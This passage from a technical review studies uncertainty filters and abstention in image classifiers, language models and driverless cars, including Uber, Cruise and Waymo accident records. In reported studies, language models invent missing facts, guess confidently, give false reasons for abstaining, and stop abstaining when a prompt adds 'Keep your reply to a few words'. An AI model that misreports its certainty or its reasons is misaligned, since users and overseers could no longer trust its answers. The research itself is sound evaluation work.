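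A deep ensemble of ten networks and several methods that use credal sets (sets of probability distributions) clearly beat the single network on the far datasets. The simplest of these credal methods, the credal wrapper, takes the lowest and highest probability that any of the ten networks gives to each class and forms the set of all distributions within these limits. Its epistemic score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. Credal relative likelihood uses the same kind of limits but trains the networks to different degrees of fit to make them more varied.

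The last two columns of the table apply the normal conversion to the reported AUROCs, so they are estimates.

| Method | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near inputs missed at 5% false alarms | Far inputs missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 71% | 71% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 70% | 64% |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 68% | 62% |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 | 66% | 62% |

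The credal wrapper used the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, so its advantage comes entirely from how it computes the score. But the score is still zero if all ten networks give the same probabilities.

On the near datasets, the ensemble was hardly better than the single network. This result may understate what ensembles can do, because all ten networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in further training. On CIFAR-10, where the networks started from different random weights, the near AUROC rose from 0.872 for a single network to 0.901 for the ensemble and 0.918 for the credal wrapper. The far AUROCs, in the same order, were 0.912, 0.928 and 0.952. Under the conversion, even an AUROC of 0.952 means a miss rate of about 24%.

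These results are consistent with the miss rates measured by Li and colleagues, who also tested a 50-layer ImageNet network on textures and on plants and animals. With the maximum softmax probability, their network missed 66% of the textures and 70% of the plants and animals. The average is 68%, compared with an estimated 71% for the single network in *probly*. In both sets of results, the detectors rank most pairs correctly but miss most OOD inputs at a strict false-alarm rate. Better methods lower the estimated miss rate on the far datasets by 7 to 9 percentage points, but still leave more than 60% of OOD inputs undetected.

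Li and colleagues consider the whole approach misguided, while Hofman and colleagues treat OOD detection as a useful, if imperfect, test of epistemic uncertainty. The approach is useful for comparing methods, since the differences between them are larger than the variation between runs. But Li and colleagues are right about detectors like these when a filter has to catch new classes on its own.

The average also hides large differences between datasets. The deep ensemble's AUROC was 0.849 on one near dataset and 0.717 on the other, which correspond to miss rates of about 57% and 80%. It did better on the first near dataset than on either far one, so a shift that looks small to a person may be easier to detect than one that looks large.

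A medical example suggests that the pattern extends beyond images. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained five networks on records of intensive-care patients and tested whether they could detect records of newborns. The mutual information among the networks had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for softmax confidence. Converted in the same way, these figures mean that a filter using mutual information would miss about 75% of the newborns, and one using softmax confidence would miss about 82%.

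### The best score depends on the task

A filter has to catch mistakes on familiar inputs and also detect unfamiliar ones. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, show that these tasks need different uncertainty scores. To minimize the average loss on accepted inputs at every level of strictness, a filter should accept the inputs with the lowest expected loss first. The best available estimate of that loss is total uncertainty, both aleatoric and epistemic, computed with the same loss function that defines a mistake. For OOD detection, mutual information, which measures only epistemic uncertainty, performed best in their experiments.

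They compared the mutual information with an epistemic score based on zero-one loss, which counts only whether the predicted label is wrong. Suppose three networks put the probability of a hazard at 55%, 75% and 95%. All three predict a hazard, so the zero-one score is zero, but the mutual information is 0.11 bits because the probabilities differ. When ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect images from CIFAR-100, the mutual information had an AUROC of 0.860 and the zero-one score had one of 0.762. For active learning, in which a system chooses which new examples people should label, the zero-one score worked best.

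In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues found that the choice of uncertainty score can also change which method looks best. Among nine methods tested on CIFAR-100 images, an ensemble trained to be unusually diverse had the second-highest AUROC with mutual information (0.879) but the third-lowest with the zero-one score (0.600). The choice of score made little difference for selective prediction, where the system abstains on its least certain cases.

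Some methods did better than the single network at selective prediction but worse at OOD detection, or the reverse. On ImageNet, a Bayesian neural network was slightly better at selective prediction but worse at detecting near-OOD images (AUROC 0.748 versus 0.777). The Laplace approximation was worse at selective prediction but better at detecting far-OOD images (0.821 versus 0.779). The most extreme case was a CIFAR-10 ensemble whose members share everything except the last layer. It was slightly better than the single network at selective prediction, but its AUROC for OOD detection was about 0.50, no better than chance. Someone who chose this ensemble because it catches ordinary mistakes and then filtered on its epistemic score would have no protection against new classes.

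Results for the same method can also differ between studies. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to build credal sets from a single trained network by shifting its outputs as far as possible without making the training data too improbable. In that paper's CIFAR-10 tests, ensemble-based methods had only slightly higher AUROCs. In *probly*, which shares several authors and also uses CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC was 0.616 on near and 0.600 on far datasets, well below the single network's. Different settings may explain part of the discrepancy between the studies.

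The deep ensemble's AUROC for CIFAR-100 images also varied, from 0.860 in the 2025 paper to 0.901 in *probly*. That difference is larger than the ensemble's advantage over a single network within *probly*, so comparing methods across papers is unreliable. A designer who takes a detector from a published ranking would have to measure its miss rate again on the filter's own network and threshold, with examples of the shifts that matter most.

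## Tests of abstention in language models

A language model writes free text, so it can reply that it doesn't know, whereas an image classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list. To make a system abstain, some designers compute an uncertainty score for each answer and withhold the answers that score above a threshold. Others instruct the model to decline when it is unsure, which leaves the decision to the model.

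### Signals that an answer is uncertain

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A common score based on these probabilities is

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens).

Perplexity is 1 if every token has a probability of 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall. Because it is an average, it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a model answers a question about a date with a single token that has a probability of 0.3, the perplexity is 3.3. If the same token ends a sentence of 20 tokens and the other 19 each have a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is only 1.07.

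Designers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In a variant called P(True), they show the model its own answer in a new conversation and ask whether it is "correct" or "incorrect". The score is the probability the model assigns to "correct". Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that this score is not the probability that the answer is correct until someone recalibrates it on questions with known answers.

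Another signal is agreement among several answers to the same question. Comparing the exact words would exaggerate the disagreement, since "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy therefore groups the sampled answers by meaning. If p_m is the share of answers with meaning m, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_m log₂ p_m.

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. If six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the entropy is 1.30 bits. The entropy is zero if all ten answers mean the same city, even if that city is Sydney and every answer is wrong.

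Ten samples can also agree by luck. A model that gives a particular answer 80% of the time will repeat it in all ten samples about 11% of the time. More samples would reveal this kind of uncertainty, but they would not help with a model that always outputs Sydney.

### False beliefs and missing premises

A filter on any of these signals assumes that the language model is more likely to be wrong when the signal shows more uncertainty. The filter uses the signal as a statistical model of the language model's errors, and this statistical model is misspecified if some errors do not affect the signal.

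Sampling a language model repeatedly can fail to reveal a false belief it learned in training. Each sample makes new random choices but comes from the same trained model, so a misconception that was common in the training text can appear in every sample. An ensemble has the same weakness when all its networks share a bias.

Recalibration corrects the average confidence for answers with the same score, but it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. If 15% of the answers with zero entropy are wrong, a designer can learn this from past questions and report 85% confidence for every such answer. But zero is the lowest possible entropy, so even the strictest threshold accepts all of these answers, including the 15% that are wrong.

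A different error occurs when the question itself leaves out a fact needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give their dog, prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning her weight. If the model assumes a 20-kilogram dog each time, it recommends 100 mg in all ten samples and the entropy is zero. A 5-kilogram dog would get four times the right dose.

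### Questions that have no good answer

AbstentionBench tests abstention with more than 35,000 questions from 20 data sets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, or leave out something the model needs to know. Kirichenko and colleagues created unanswerable mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question in existing ones. A problem about a shopping trip might then consist only of "How much money does she have left?"

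The study measured how often each of 20 models abstained from answering questions when it should have. It did not put a threshold on an uncertainty score. A request for clarification or a clear caveat counted as abstention. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may not be real.

The models abstained well on questions with no known answer and poorly on the other kinds. Results ranged from near-perfect abstention on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on a medical set with missing patient details. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average. More accurate models abstained better on the shortened mathematics problems but worse on questions whose answers had changed since training.

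Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two models with this training abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They often invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer, even when they had expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning. Letting them reason longer raised their accuracy but generally reduced abstention further.

One likely cause is that this training rewards answers a computer can check, and "the question lacks a number" is seldom one of them. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a version after each stage of training. The stage that rewarded checkable answers reduced abstention.

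Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A carefully written instruction improved the models' abstention, although the researchers doubt that it taught the models to reason about uncertainty.

### Medical questions without the right option

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) counted confident errors directly. The researchers replaced the correct option in each of 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Five models had to choose an option and state their confidence. Choosing the new option counted as abstention, and any other choice was wrong.

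The last column of the table shows how many of the wrong answers a filter would stop if it accepted only answers with a stated confidence above 80%.

| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong with confidence above 80% | Errors the filter would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 62% | 43% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 63% | 42% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 81% | 19% | 77% |
| Llama-3 8B | 16% | 84% | 83% | 2% |
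| Mistral 7B | 24% | 76% | 76% | under 1% |

(For Llama-3, the paper gives a total of 80% wrong, which is less than its own figure for confident errors. The table uses 100% minus the abstentions, which is how the paper defines the total.)

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its stated confidence was a much better warning of errors. A designer who compared only abstention rates would have chosen the wrong model for a filter based on confidence. But GPT-5's confident errors still rose from 3% of the original questions to 19% of the altered ones. Its average confidence on the original questions was 81%, so a threshold of 80% would probably also have blocked many correct answers.

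A model's stated confidence can also disagree with its token probabilities. Llama-3's stated confidence averaged 97%, but the average token probability of the option it chose was 28%. The top option of four always has at least 25%, so either the model was close to guessing or something went wrong when the researchers extracted the probabilities. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 86% and its token probability 88%, and a filter on token probability would hardly have helped.

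Tahermazandarani and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of missing clinical information, but they removed only the right option and kept all the patient details. A model that knew the right answer might therefore have rejected "insufficient information" as false and picked the closest remaining option. The test does show that models give confident answers when every definite option is wrong, as happens when a filter's designer has left out the category that applies.

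In a second experiment, the researchers kept the correct option and added warnings, for example that some clinical details might be incomplete. Accuracy and average confidence hardly changed, which they consider a failure. That judgment seems too harsh, since nothing was missing and the strongest warning did reduce GPT-4o's confident errors from 18% to 13% of all questions.

### How often leading models guess

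Newer models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name for the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions and allows no search or other tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

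The test's hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

One measure of abstention is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum reasoning effort and the Gemini models at high effort. At these rates, if each model failed to answer 1,000 questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give 590 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon would give 40.

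The share of a model's answers that are wrong differs from the rate because it also depends on how much the model knows. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and readers can use it to work out both percentages. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
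|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives more right answers than either Gemini model, but about one in five of its answers is wrong. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Claude, while a system that acts on answers automatically would be safer with Gemini 4 Argon.

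A leading model can therefore avoid a high rate. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the firm's overall index when its results came out. But progress isn't steady. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the revised set of questions, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

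The rate counts a wrong answer the same whether the model guessed or was confidently mistaken, although Artificial Analysis describes it as a tendency to guess. The two errors need different remedies. Better instructions or training can discourage guessing, but a confidently mistaken model has no reason to abstain. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% suggests that confident mistakes need not be common on questions like these. The test excludes ambiguous questions and gives each question a single correct answer, so it does not cover missing premises.

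### Obeying a stated scoring rule

The instruction "Answer only if you are confident" includes no confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues have proposed stating a threshold t in the prompt, along with a scoring rule in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and abstaining t. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p points on average, so it should answer only if p is greater than t.

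Moon tested in November 2026 whether open models follow this rule. In the main experiments, Moon asked short factual questions to twelve versions of four models. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the versions came from three stages of training. In half of the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

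| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line greatly changed how often the models abstained, while changing the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, the models even abstained slightly less when the threshold was higher. For one version, decisions on 40% of the questions were inconsistent, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

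With the line, the models answered 7% to 9% of the questions at every threshold, and 81% to 84% of those answers were right. That is far too cautious for a threshold of 50% and not cautious enough for one of 90%. Someone who saw only the 92% abstention rate at t = 0.9 might have concluded the models were following a strict rule.

The models might have failed because they didn't know their own chances of being right. Moon therefore gave them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Some seemed to rely partly on their own judgement of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the result doesn't prove that they couldn't apply the rule.

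A simple program can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model answer every question, recalibrated its P(True) score on questions with known answers, and accepted an answer only if the score exceeded t. At t = 0.5, this rule accepted 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right. At t = 0.9, it accepted 4%, of which 89% were right. At t = 0.5, the average score was clearly better than with the "I abstain" line, but the advantage was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9.

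These were small models, and larger ones may do better. Moon notes that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test did abstain more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they still scored lower than if they had always abstained.

### Abstention caused by wording

Models also abstain on questions they could have answered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,000 logic problems in which a conclusion is either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average. In the worst case, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 62% to 23% on one of the two problem sets. Adding "Unknown" to questions with four options made little difference.

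When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. The researchers conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers the abstention. But one model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty", so some of these choices may still have reflected real doubt.

To test whether the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and repeated the questions. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, it gets k + (1 − k)/2 right, which equals 66% when k is 32%. So the models may have known the answers to only about a third of these questions. Under a rule to answer only with at least a 75% chance of being right, abstaining would usually have been correct.

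The models' explanations for abstaining were less defensible. When Ling and colleagues asked for a reason, the models responded at least 94.6% of the time that the question had no definite answer, although every question had one. In 41% of the cases, the model's written reasoning had already reached the right answer before the model chose "Unknown".

Wording can also make a model stop abstaining, which is more dangerous for a filter. Moon trained a model with 7 billion parameters to abstain according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of t = 0.75, it answered 1% of the questions. It answered more than 93% after Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", an instruction that contains no information about how likely the answers are to be right.

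### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods use a threshold outside the model to decide whether it should answer, and they set that threshold using past questions, called calibration questions. One approach samples many answers and builds a set that should contain the right one with a stated probability. This works only if the right answer appears among the samples. If it appears for only 80% of the calibration questions, the method cannot guarantee 90%.

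*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by accepting or rejecting a single answer. The designer computes an uncertainty score, such as perplexity, for the model's answers to n calibration questions and sets the threshold by the same ranking rule as in split conformal prediction. If a new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the system will answer it with a probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

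This first guarantee says nothing about whether the answer is right. For that, the designer counts the correct calibration answers, c, and finds what share of them the threshold would accept, 1 − β, with a small correction for sample size. Bayes's rule then gives

probability that an accepted answer is right ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n.

Suppose a model answers 500 of 999 calibration questions correctly, and the threshold accepts 600 answers, including 450 of the correct ones. Then 1 − β is 450/501, or 0.898, and the bound is 0.898/0.601 × 0.5005 = 74.8%. This is close to the share of accepted calibration answers that were correct, 450/600 or 75%. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the threshold would accept about 300 of the correct answers, and the bound would be about 50%, the model's ordinary accuracy.

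The proof treats c/n as the model's true probability of being right, but exchangeability makes the two equal only on average over calibration sets, so the bound can be a little too high for a particular set. At 50% accuracy, the standard deviation of c/n is 1.6 percentage points with 999 questions and 5 points with 100.

Still, Xu and colleagues' bound addresses the right quantity. An earlier method limits the probability that a system both answers and is wrong. That probability is 15% for a system that answers 60% of questions and gets a quarter of those answers wrong, and also for one that answers 20% and gets three quarters wrong. Xu and colleagues' bound would distinguish between the two systems.

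In a test with a small Gemma model and simple factual questions, both the share of questions answered and the share of accepted answers that were right exceeded their bounds over a wide range of thresholds. Xu and colleagues also developed a better score, which adjusts the model's confidence according to how strongly the fact-storing parts of the network change its internal representation of the question. Across six data sets, an average of 75.0% of the accepted answers were right, the best result among the methods they compared. A false fact stored in the network would probably affect the representation much as a true one does, so the new score may not help with false beliefs.

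Both guarantees fail if the new questions differ from the calibration questions. In the example with 600 accepted answers, suppose that 10% of the questions come from a new topic on which the model is always confident and always wrong. The system then answers 64% of all questions instead of 60%, and the share of its answers that are right falls from 75% to 63%. Someone who monitored only the abstention rate would see it fall from 40% to 36% and could conclude that the system had become slightly more capable.

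Moon measured a failure of this kind with the recalibrated P(True) threshold, which needs calibration questions that resemble the new ones, as conformal methods do. Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from well-known to obscure subjects. At t = 0.75, the filter accepted 29% of the answers, but fewer than 75% of those were right, so abstaining every time would have scored better. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious, which is the safer error.

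Even if the topic stays the same, facts go out of date, users start to leave out premises that the calibration questions always included, and a new instruction in the prompt or an update to the model can shift every score. A designer then needs new questions with known answers to recalibrate the threshold. For one model with 7 billion parameters, Moon found that calibrating on 100 such questions was not enough to beat constant abstention at t = 0.75, but calibrating on 200 was.

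## Accident records from deployed systems

Researchers who test language models or image classifiers have the correct answers, so they can count confident errors. After an accident on a public road, investigators have to reconstruct how the software interpreted its surroundings, often from data that only the company holds. Not all of the driverless cars in the public record used a threshold on uncertainty, and the records rarely include internal scores. But they often show whether the software registered any uncertainty, whether that led to a fallback such as stopping or asking a person, and what its model of the road left out.

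### Tempe: conflicting labels for one pedestrian

On March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel, but the software was driving at about 45 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline of how the software labelled the woman and where it expected her to go.

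| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
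| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognizes an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm, plans to slow gradually |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, even though the sensors had recorded them. Without those positions it could not calculate how the woman was moving, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact.

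The label "other" meant that the object was unknown. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It could therefore mark an object as unknown, but it still made a definite and optimistic prediction about how the object would move.

An ensemble filter checks whether several networks' predictions conflict at the same moment. Here the conflicting labels were spread over more than four seconds. If the software assigned each label with fairly high confidence, an uncertainty score computed separately at each moment would have stayed low, but a count of label changes would have shown that something was wrong.

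The car also had time to act on it. It was 74 metres from the point of impact with 3.9 seconds left. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it could have stopped if it had begun braking at least about 2.3 seconds before impact. The label had changed several times by then, but label changes did not trigger any response, because the software reacted only when a predicted path crossed the car's own.

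The software also had no explicit goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted the crossing from the woman's movement, but only if it had labelled her a pedestrian continuously, and it never labelled her one. The model still lacked a category for jaywalking pedestrians after Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, even though operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

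When the software finally recognized an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to. The delay was meant to prevent hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the braking the software was permitted to use could no longer prevent a collision. The software was designed to slow the car gradually in that situation, not to brake hard to reduce the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

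The main fallback was the operator, who had spent about five of the last six seconds looking down toward where she kept her phone. The NTSB names her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor. It also criticizes Uber for switching off the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking during tests. That system had its own pedestrian detection and would not have depended on the labels from Uber's software.

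Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians who cross mid-block, and to brake without the delay. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. The simulation is reasonable evidence that the changes fix this failure, but much weaker evidence about other hazards, because the designers knew from the crash which hazard to account for.

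### Cruise: a fallback based on a wrong belief

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, but then classified the collision as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors about the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her, and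 the car's own position. The two accounts are consistent if the tracking was accurate before the collision and failed during it.

Pulling over after a side impact is sensible because it clears the lane, but when a person is under the car, any movement can injure them further. The software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, so it started the wrong safety manoeuvre. A filter that detected high uncertainty and made the car pull over would have caused the same harm.

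The public version of Exponent's crash analysis is redacted (Koopman, 2024). Without knowing the probability the software assigned to a side impact, outsiders can't tell whether its estimate included any uncertainty that a filter could have used.

Even a confident model may not be confident enough to justify pulling over. Suppose that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane. Pulling over is worthwhile only if the probability that someone is under the car is below 0.1%. If the car's model assigns 99% probability to a side impact and 1% to a trapped pedestrian, the car should stay where it is. A confidence threshold chosen for ordinary driving would probably allow the car to pull over.

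### School buses and a wrong answer from a person

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In December 2025, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled the software of 3,067 cars because some had stopped or begun to stop for such a bus and then driven on too early. Waymo reported the problem to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

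Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, some cars recognized a school bus and correctly waited for it, but then mispredicted its intentions, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on. The recall report doesn't mention whether any of the cars sent a request for remote help. Waymo's engineers identified the fault after the rate of these violations rose, and the company finished updating the fleet in mid-November.

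On January 12, 2026, two months after the update, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, did request help with a school bus. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

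In this case, the software flagged uncertainty, which triggered both a safe action and a request to a person, who gave the wrong answer. As in the off-switch game, the value of deferring depends on how reliable the person is. The car was already in a safe position when it sent the request.

A car could combine an agent's answer with its own evidence. Suppose its sensor data gives a 90% probability that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If an agent answers "No", the odds that the signals are active are 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.47, a probability of 32%. That is far too high to justify driving past children, so the car should wait or ask a second agent. This calculation needs a reliable initial probability from the car, which a misspecified model may not provide. The NTSB does not report what probability the car assigned.

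In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. NHTSA intends to determine the causes. If wrong answers from agents caused many of the later incidents, better uncertainty scores would not prevent them.

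### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The system again detected the uncertainty but responded too weakly. Slowing down is often a good response to moderate uncertainty, and ATOM-CBF's safety margins, which grow with uncertainty, have a similar effect. But slowing down does not help much if the water is too deep to cross at any speed. The report does not mention a request for remote help.

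As an interim measure, Waymo used weather information and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This restriction doesn't depend on the car's uncertainty, so it also works when the car detects no danger. However, it requires someone to know in advance where and when floods are likely.

Closed freeway lanes were a harder problem because some cars apparently registered no uncertainty. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo cars failed to recognize signs for closed ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to cars that failed to recognize the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

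A fleet's errors can cluster, as these seven in one day show, because cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, much as networks in an ensemble can share a bias. If a second car follows the first, that is therefore little evidence that the lane is open.

In June, Waymo updated the software to recognize construction zones better and to slow down when the car detects that it may be in one. The company also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter a zone. Slowing down is a response to uncertainty, so it helps only if the software flags a possible zone.

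The incidents continued. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. As with the floods, Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars out of the situation.

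### How often filters fail or work

These cases show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it happened, but not how often it happens. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, issued over about seven weeks. That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles involved no school bus. A useful rate would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

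The number of violations is uncertain too. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and the school district documented 19 violations. A car that makes a similar error where nobody is filming may leave no public record. NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had occurred before the one that prompted its investigation.

Companies also control much of the evidence. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. Cruise acknowledges that one of the state's reasons was the company's alleged failure to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian.

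A filter's successes are even harder to count than its failures, because a car that stops for a bus, asks an agent and gets the right answer does not appear in an accident report. Ten recorded failures could come from a filter that caught 10 of 20 dangerous situations or from one that caught 9,990 of 10,000. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it covers the whole system and does not separate the dangers that a filter caught from the far more numerous situations in which the driving software made no error.
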